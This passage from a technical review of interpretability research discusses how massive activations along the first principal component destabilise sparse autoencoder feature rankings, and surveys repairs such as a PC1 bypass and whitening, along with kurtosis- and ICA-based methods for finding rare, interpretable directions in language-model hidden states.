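### A penalty on feature strengths

If tiles exist because large strengths cost nothing, charging for them should help. In the two-feature example, the strengths add up to a/cos θ, which is 3.2a when cos²θ is 0.1. A single feature along PC1 needs only a. Delisle and Tan therefore added a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths:

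loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β · (z₁ + z₂ + …)

| GPT-2, penalty β | Top-50 sharing | Active features per token | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 64.0 | 13.9% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 63.8 | 13.9% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 63.5 | 13.9% |

With the penalty, reproducibility rose sharply while sparsity and reconstruction barely changed, which is strong evidence that the training objective causes the instability. But the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, contrary to the simple argument that the penalty would replace the tiles with one feature along PC1. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50. Different runs now found similar partly aligned features, even when the features were compared only by their parts outside PC1.

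The penalty also needs careful tuning. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that clipped large gradients, the same β of 0.3 left only 53 of 3,072 features active, and the SAE explained none of the content variance.

Results from other SAE designs fit the same explanation. An older design replaces TopK with a ReLU, which sets negative strengths to zero, and always penalizes the sum of the strengths. Its top-50 sharing was between 95% and 100% in all eight models tested. Two designs that don't penalize large strengths, BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU, showed the inversion wherever PC1 accounted for at least 93% of the variance.

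This may help explain why *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found TopK SAEs less reproducible than ReLU ones at the same sparsity. In one test on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of an SAE's 131,000 features were shared between seeds. However, that SAE was trained on a feed-forward block instead of the hidden state, and tiles are too rare to account for most of the other 70%.

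### Taking PC1 out before training

Delisle and Tan recommend a repair they call a bypass. They subtract the mean from each hidden state, then the component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add both back to the reconstruction before the model continues. The language model still receives its massive activations, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct them.

A cheaper alternative keeps the existing SAE and leaves every feature with a squared cosine of at least 0.01 to PC1 out of the ranking. The table gives the share of features that recur in another run:

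| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 without PC1-aligned features | Top 50 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

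In the models with an inverted ranking, the bypass raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Excluding PC1-aligned features from the ranking worked about as well, so a reproducible ranking doesn't require retraining.

Two controls support PC1 as the cause. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 49 further components brought little or no improvement. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, sharing was already 96% and the bypass did not improve it.

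Retraining improves the reconstruction, lowering content FVU by 34% in Qwen but by only 1% to 5% in the other models. At tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on directions aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for content. The bypass adds one number per token, the amount of PC1, but this explains little of Qwen's gain, because an SAE with 63 active features and that extra number kept 99% of the improvement.

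Reconstructions made with the bypass also increase the language model's loss less. Replacing Qwen's hidden states with a standard SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.115, compared with 0.065 with the bypass, a 44% smaller increase. In GPT-2 the increase was 8% smaller.

Delisle and Tan then tested whether the new rankings contain more useful features. They picked five of the top 50 features and copied their activation strengths from one sentence to another to try to make the model switch between "is" and "are". In Pythia-1.4B, the success rate was zero with the standard ranking, 32% when PC1-aligned features were left out, and 38% with the bypass. In Pythia-160M, it was zero with every ranking, so reproducible features aren't always useful.

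### Where the repair makes little difference

The two Gemma 2 models had no inversion to correct. PC1 accounts for 70% and 78% of their variance, and their most important features were already highly reproducible.

The bypass also had little effect on sparse probing results, which measure how well a classifier can recognize a property from a few SAE features. With 20 features, average accuracy on four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Evidently, a standard SAE contains enough ordinary features for these tasks that the selection method did not have to choose tiles.

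Removing PC1 changed which features ranked highest, but runs still shared between 44% and 68% of the whole dictionary. Massive activations explain a small but conspicuous part of SAE instability.

Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each top feature and another predict from the description where the feature would be active. The bypass improved these predictions in Qwen, GPT-2 and the Pythia models but made them worse in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's tiles are active almost only at the beginning-of-text token, which probably makes them easy to describe.

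### Released SAEs and norm filtering

Developers of public SAEs already treat extreme tokens in different ways, and the gap between total and content FVU depends heavily on what they do. Delisle and Tan measured it for several releases:

| Released SAEs | Treatment of extreme tokens | Median ratio of content to total FVU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Each hidden state scaled to length 1 | 1.03 |
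| Llama Scope | Start and end tokens excluded | 1.02 |
| Gemma Scope | Start and end tokens excluded | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Start and end tokens excluded | 2.1 |
| Qwen Scope | None, all tokens evaluated | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope | Hidden states over five times the median length excluded | 1.03 |

The low ratio for OpenAI's SAEs depends on measuring the error after scaling. On the original hidden states, the ratio for the same GPT-2 dictionary is 10.9.

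Qwen Scope's SAEs were trained without hidden states that had extremely large norms, so evaluating them on all tokens includes inputs of a kind excluded from training. On all tokens, one of these SAEs, for layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, had a content FVU of 20.8, where any value above 1 is worse than always predicting the average. Excluding the hidden states with extremely large norms reduced its content FVU to 0.34 but raised its total FVU from 0.23 to 0.33. Total FVU was therefore better on the data where the SAE's content FVU was far worse.

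An SAE trained on filtered data should therefore not replace the hidden states of sink tokens. Delisle and Tan trained one on GPT-2 that reconstructed ordinary tokens slightly better than a standard SAE. But using its reconstructions at every token gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE.

Variance explained may also miss differences between SAEs in other releases. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presented SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. Doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but preserved more of the model's performance. A dominant first principal component (PC1) would produce this pattern, but the pattern also appeared in the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, so it may have another cause.

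### Features that track a token's length

Massive activations affect very few tokens, but the hidden states of other tokens also differ in length. A standard SAE scores a feature with the dot product of the hidden state and the feature's encoder vector, so a long hidden state gives high scores even to features that match its direction poorly.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the dot product with

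score = c · ‖x‖^a · cos(x, w) + bias

where w is the feature's encoder vector and a and c are learned. Length has no effect at a = 0, and a = 1 gives the usual dot product. In layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, training settled on an a of about 0.26 when all features shared one value, and on an average of 0.08 when each had its own.

Naihin and Stambler then compared the two dictionaries, each with about 65,000 features. Only 8,661 of the standard SAE's features had a counterpart in the new one. The other 55,789 were mostly active on tokens whose hidden states had large norms, with 86% of their activity in the top quarter of tokens by norm. Both SAEs explained 77% of the variance, but a classifier using the single best feature reached an average accuracy of 81% with the new SAE and 67% with the standard one. When both SAEs were restricted to the matched features, the gap shrank to 2 points, so most of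 the advantage came from features that the standard SAE lacked.

The accuracy gain held across three seeds and several TopK-like designs, though it was only 3.4 points in Gemma-2-2B. Standard SAEs did better on sentiment, and the gain disappeared in deep layers of models that use LayerNorm. A feature that tracks length may still be meaningful, because length may correlate with properties that the eight probing tasks didn't cover. Automatic descriptions worked about equally well for both kinds of SAE.

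One of Naihin and Stambler's results is hard to reconcile with the others. In the quarter of tokens with the longest hidden states, the standard SAE's error was 185 times the variance within that quarter. For the SAE to explain 77% of the variance overall, the variance within that quarter would have to be about 1/200 of the variance across all tokens. They say that quarter's variance is comparatively small, but such a large difference is surprising for the longest hidden states.

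### Whitening

Whitening goes further than removing PC1, because it gives all principal components the same variance. It expresses each hidden state in terms of its components and divides each one by its standard deviation:

y(i) = vᵢ · (x − mean) / √λᵢ

where vᵢ is the i-th component and λᵢ its variance. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B with and without this step. For TopK SAEs, accuracy with the single best feature rose from 75.4% to 80.9%, while the variance explained fell from 83.7% to 79.4%. Two tests of how cleanly the features separate concepts showed no significant change. ReLU SAEs improved on both of these tests as well.

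Removing PC1 probably doesn't explain the better probing accuracy. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, the bypass changed single-feature accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, with no consistent direction. Whitening also amplifies hundreds of weaker components, which may contain the useful features, but Sarawatula and Klindt point out that it can amplify noise in the same way.

For reconstruction, however, PC1 accounts for nearly all of the benefit. With the same number of coefficients, whitening reduced Qwen's content FVU by 39% and the bypass by 38%. But whitening raised total FVU to 2.4 times its standard value, while the bypass lowered it. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, whitening made content FVU slightly worse.

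### Is PC1 an artefact?

PC1's share of the variance varies with text length and token selection, but the models' predictions depend on the signal along it. Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 direction from the output of a single early feed-forward block. This raised the loss from 2.6 to 10.9 in Llama-3.1-8B (layer 2) and from 2.6 to 10.1 in Qwen-2.5-7B (layer 4). Removing a random direction instead had no effect.

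They also restored the original amount of PC1 at the middle layer, where they trained their SAEs. The loss stayed above 10 in both models, so the layers between the removal and the restoration must depend on the signal. In GPT-2, however, removing PC1 from either of the two early blocks that contribute most to it did no harm, perhaps because the other blocks supply enough of the signal.

The tiles that a TopK SAE uses to rebuild PC1 are an artefact, since they change with every run while the PC1 direction doesn't depend on the SAE's random seed. Treating PC1 as one separate number is therefore reasonable for finding features of the text. It is less suitable for studying attention sinks, because the SAE then doesn't represent the signal that creates them.

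## Rare features that variance hides and kurtosis can show

A feature's variance depends on both its strength and how often it is active, so a strong feature that is almost never active can have the same variance as a weak one that always varies. Kurtosis can distinguish the two, though only within limits.

### Variance and kurtosis of a rare feature

Suppose a feature has strength a at a fraction p of tokens and 0 at the rest. Its variance is a² · p(1 − p), by the same calculation as for rare tokens with massive activations. The active tokens lie (1 − p)a above the mean and the others pa below it, so averaging the fourth powers of these distances gives

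fourth central moment = a⁴ · p(1 − p) · (1 − 3p(1 − p))
kurtosis = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3

The kurtosis depends only on p, because the strength a cancels out. With p = 0.001 and a = 31.6, the variance is about 1 and the kurtosis is about 998. A standard Gaussian also has variance 1, but its kurtosis is 3.

If this feature lies along one direction and an independent standard Gaussian lies along another at right angles to it, the covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, just as it would if both were Gaussian. Every direction in the plane has variance 1, so principal component analysis (PCA) cannot distinguish the feature's direction from any other. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) makes the same point about images, explaining that PCA cannot model heavy tails because it uses only the covariance matrix.

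### Noise and missing examples

In a real hidden state, feature directions overlap, so measuring one feature also picks up interference from the others. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, expect this interference to be roughly Gaussian, because it is a sum of many contributions.

A rule from Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, shows what such noise does to kurtosis. For a variable x with mean zero, let

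K(x) = mean of x⁴ − 3 · (mean of x²)²

which is the excess kurtosis times the squared variance. If x and y are independent, K(x + y) = K(x) + K(y), and K is zero for a Gaussian. Adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 therefore leaves K unchanged but raises the variance. For small p, this gives

excess kurtosis ≈ pa⁴ / (1 + pa²)²

The table shows the exact values:

| Share of tokens where the feature is active | Strength 5 | Strength 10 | Strength 31.6 |
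|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.7 | 23.5 | 78 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 248 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 | 1.0 | 82 |

When a feature is active on one token in 1,000, halving its strength from 10 to 5 lowers the excess kurtosis from about 8 to 0.6. A rarer feature always has higher kurtosis if there is no noise, but noise makes kurtosis peak when the feature's variance equals the noise variance, at pa² = 1. As the feature becomes rarer than that, its kurtosis falls and it becomes harder to detect.

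An excess kurtosis of 0.6 is still detectable along a known direction, because an estimate from 10,000 Gaussian values is typically off by only about 0.05. Finding an unknown direction is much harder. For example, one million tokens of Gaussian noise in 2,304 channels, the width of Gemma-2-2B, contain no features. But the direction that points at any one token has a value of about 48 at that token and ordinary values everywhere else, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 5. A search for high kurtosis could therefore find a false feature at any token. Conversely, a real feature that never occurs in the sample affects neither variance nor kurtosis.

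### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for the directions along which the data's values are least Gaussian. As Hyvärinen and Oja explain, a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables are, so a direction that mixes several features looks more Gaussian than one that follows a single feature. ICA first whitens the data, giving every direction a variance of 1, then rotates the axes to make the values along them as non-Gaussian as possible. In the two-direction example, the excess kurtosis at an angle θ from the rare feature is about 995 · cos⁴θ. It is 995 along the feature, 249 at 45 degrees and 0 along the Gaussian direction, so ICA would find the feature.

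ICA can measure non-Gaussianity with functions other than kurtosis. Hyvärinen's *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* shows that almost any error function works, including some that are robust against outliers. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) uses log cosh, which grows almost linearly for large values. In the example with 2,304 channels, the single value of 48 adds about 5 to the mean fourth power, which is 3 for a Gaussian. It adds only 0.00005 to the mean of log cosh, which is about 0.37 for a Gaussian, so the spurious direction no longer stands out.

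Standard ICA finds at most as many directions as the model has channels. If the model stores more features than that, ICA can't separate them all, whereas an SAE can learn more directions.

### Are heavy-tailed directions easier to interpret?

In GPT-2's feed-forward blocks, heavy tails are associated with neurons that recur across training runs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five models trained from different random seeds. In one model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons closely matched a neuron in the other models, responding to the same inputs. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Their inputs to the nonlinear function had very high kurtosis across tokens, while the kurtosis for the remaining neurons was usually about 3.

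Cunningham and colleagues tested directly whether kurtosis is linked to interpretability in SAE features from small Pythia models. A feature's interpretability score is the correlation between its actual activations and those that a language model predicts from an automatically generated description of the feature. The paper reports the correlation between this score and kurtosis as 0.24 in the text but 0.15 in the table. For skewness, which measures asymmetry, it reports 0.19 and 0.20. Even at 0.24, kurtosis accounts for less than 6% of the variation in the scores. The correlation for variance was only 0.02.

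These correlations could be too low because SAE training makes all the features sparse, which leaves out most of the low-kurtosis directions needed for comparison. They could also be too high because the scoring mixes a feature's strongest examples with random text, and a large gap between the two makes the activations easier to predict. Cunningham and colleagues also scored directions from simpler methods. ICA did better than PCA, random directions and single channels, and it matched the SAE in one layer.

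In a larger test, *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han) applied ICA to one million hidden states from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. Excess kurtosis across tokens was close to 0 along random directions, higher along SAE directions and highest along ICA directions. The ICA result mainly confirms that the search worked, since ICA looks for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because SAE training doesn't aim for kurtosis, although it does reward sparse activity, which tends to produce heavy tails.

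To test whether people can interpret these directions, they tried to label 50 randomly chosen ICA components in each model. Of the 150 components, they labelled 127 with high confidence and found no clear label for 8. One GPT-2 component, for example, responds to the word "after". Its score was −22.4 in a sentence with "after" and −1.0 in the same sentence with "when" instead. (The sign of an ICA component is arbitrary.) A second annotator wrote new prompts to test the 127 confident labels and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported.

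The audit has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that people would find random directions or principal components harder to label. The second annotator also knew the original labels, and the sample contained only components on which the search had settled.

Liu and Han list the excess kurtosis of all 150 components in the audit. Only one of the ten components below 2 has a label of high or medium confidence, compared with 134 of the 140 above 2. Higher kurtosis beyond that point doesn't raise this proportion, which is 96% between 2 and 50 and 94% above 50. Kurtosis therefore works better here for discarding nearly Gaussian directions than for ranking the rest. However, the annotators could see each component's kurtosis while labelling it, which may have influenced their confidence.

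One reason for the link may be that high-kurtosis components tend to respond to simple patterns. Liu and Han cut the text before a token down to its last few words and looked for the shortest version that kept a component among the 15 strongest. Components with higher kurtosis needed less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A detector for a single word is easy to recognize from a few examples, but a component that tracks a repeated section header is harder to recognize because the explanation lies further back in the text. Kurtosis may therefore be a better measure of how easy a direction is to describe than of how much it matters to the model.

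### Classification with ICA and PCA

Liu and Han also tested how well a few components can identify properties of a text, such as whether a news article is about world affairs. For each property, they picked the k components whose average values differed most between texts with and without the property, and trained a classifier on those alone. ICA consistently beat PCA in all three models when averaged over eight datasets, and was competitive with public SAEs.

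If ICA and PCA start from the same hidden states and keep every component, their outputs contain the same information, because ICA only rescales and rotates the principal components. But ICA concentrates the information about a topic in fewer components, which is good evidence that non-Gaussianity is a better guide than variance for choosing a small set of directions.

It is weaker evidence that the model itself uses those directions. In a second test, Liu and Han removed the components most associated with one category and measured how the classifiers' outputs changed. With small and medium numbers of components, ICA affected the intended category more selectively than SAEs did, but SAEs caught up as the number grew. The test measures effects on added classifiers, not on the model's own predictions. Liu and Han also warn that its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

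### High kurtosis without a meaningful feature

Massive activations have some of the highest kurtosis in a model, even though they carry little information about the text. The same can be true of SAE features. In Delisle and Tan's Llama-3.1-8B SAE, the tiles that rebuild PC1 are active almost only at the beginning-of-text token. Such a tile would have a kurtosis of 126 if it were active with constant strength at one token in 128, even though it is unlikely to recur in an SAE trained from another seed.

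Liu and Han reduced the influence of extreme tokens by dividing each hidden state by its norm before running ICA, which made ICA converge much more reliably. In GPT-2, the number of layers where every component converged rose from 2 to 8 out of 12. With the slowest 5% of components excluded, it rose from 6 to 10.

But dividing by length doesn't remove the heavy tail, because sink tokens remain just as rare. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a sink, and all the sinks point the same way in a space of 4,096 channels. After normalization, each sink has a value of 1 along that direction, while a typical token has a value of about 1/64. The excess kurtosis along the direction is about 640, so ICA could return it as a component. The audit found a GPT-2 component for positions early in a document, with an excess kurtosis of 11, though this need not be a sink.

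Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, ran into a similar problem with a different kind of kurtosis. They scored how strongly a neuron's output weights promote each word in the vocabulary, then measured the kurtosis of those scores. The median neuron among those already known to represent a single concept had higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B. But when they searched for directions with the highest kurtosis, the search often ended at "glitch tokens", vocabulary entries that received too little training and have extreme vectors. They had to exclude known glitch tokens before the search gave useful results.

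### Meaningful features with low kurtosis

A feature can also be meaningful and have low kurtosis. An on/off feature has a kurtosis of exactly 3 when it is active at about 21% of tokens, and 1 when it is active at half of them. A feature for French text could easily be that common in a multilingual sample. At 21%, its skewness of 1.4 would still distinguish it from a Gaussian, but its kurtosis would not. A property that varies smoothly, such as how formal a text is, might follow a Gaussian so closely that neither measure would detect it.

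In *ICA Lens*, a Gemma component for phrases about when something happened has an excess kurtosis of only 1.2, but the annotators labelled it with high confidence.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the neurons of a Llama model. Their kurtosis was about 3.9 on film reviews and 4.0 on encyclopedia entries, not far above the Gaussian value of 3. But within a single neuron, different concepts occupied different ranges of activation, with limited overlap. A search for heavy tails would rank such a neuron low, even though its activation carries a good deal of information about the text.

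### Distinguishing a rare feature from a sink token

The kurtosis formula depends only on p, so a sink at the start of every 1,000-token text has the same kurtosis as a feature that is active at one token in 1,000. Changing the text or the hidden state should separate them:

| Change | Rare feature of the content | Sink at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the token for an unrelated one | Disappears | Stays |
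| Add a sentence before the text | Stays with its word | Moves to the new first token |
| Replace each value with the average for its position | Disappears | Stays |
| Replace each value with the average over all tokens | A few predictions get worse | Predictions get worse throughout the text |

Liu and Han's paired prompts, such as "after" and "when", are an example of the first change. They work less well for a sink at a full stop, because replacing the full stop with a word can also remove the sink. Comparing two full stops in the same text helps in LLaMA2-7B, because a punctuation feature should be active at both, while massive activations appear only at the first.

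Shortening the text to only the target token can make a component that detects sinks look like one that detects a single word. The target becomes the first token, and in a model like GPT-2 nearly any first token becomes a sink, so the component would seem to need just that one token. Adding text in front of the target avoids this problem.

Leaving the first position out of the sample is simpler than adding text, but it doesn't remove sinks at other positions, such as those in Qwen-2.5-7B. A component that depends on position can still represent a meaningful feature. For example, one of Liu and Han's Qwen components responds to the start of an article after its title, which is a property of the text.

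Replacing a direction's value with its average across texts at the same position preserves a sink at the first token, as in GPT-2 and Llama, but nearly erases a rare feature, which is inactive at most positions in most texts. Averaging only over tokens where the direction is strongly active would not distinguish sinks from rare features, because a feature that always activates at the same strength would also keep its value. Sinks whose position depends on the text, as in Pythia and Qwen, can fail the per-position test and look like content.

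The average loss is a poor measure of whether the model needs a rare feature. If removing the feature raises the loss by 2 at the one token in 1,000 where it is active, the average rises by only 0.002, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Researchers can see the effect by measuring the loss at the tokens where the feature is active and at later tokens that depend on them.
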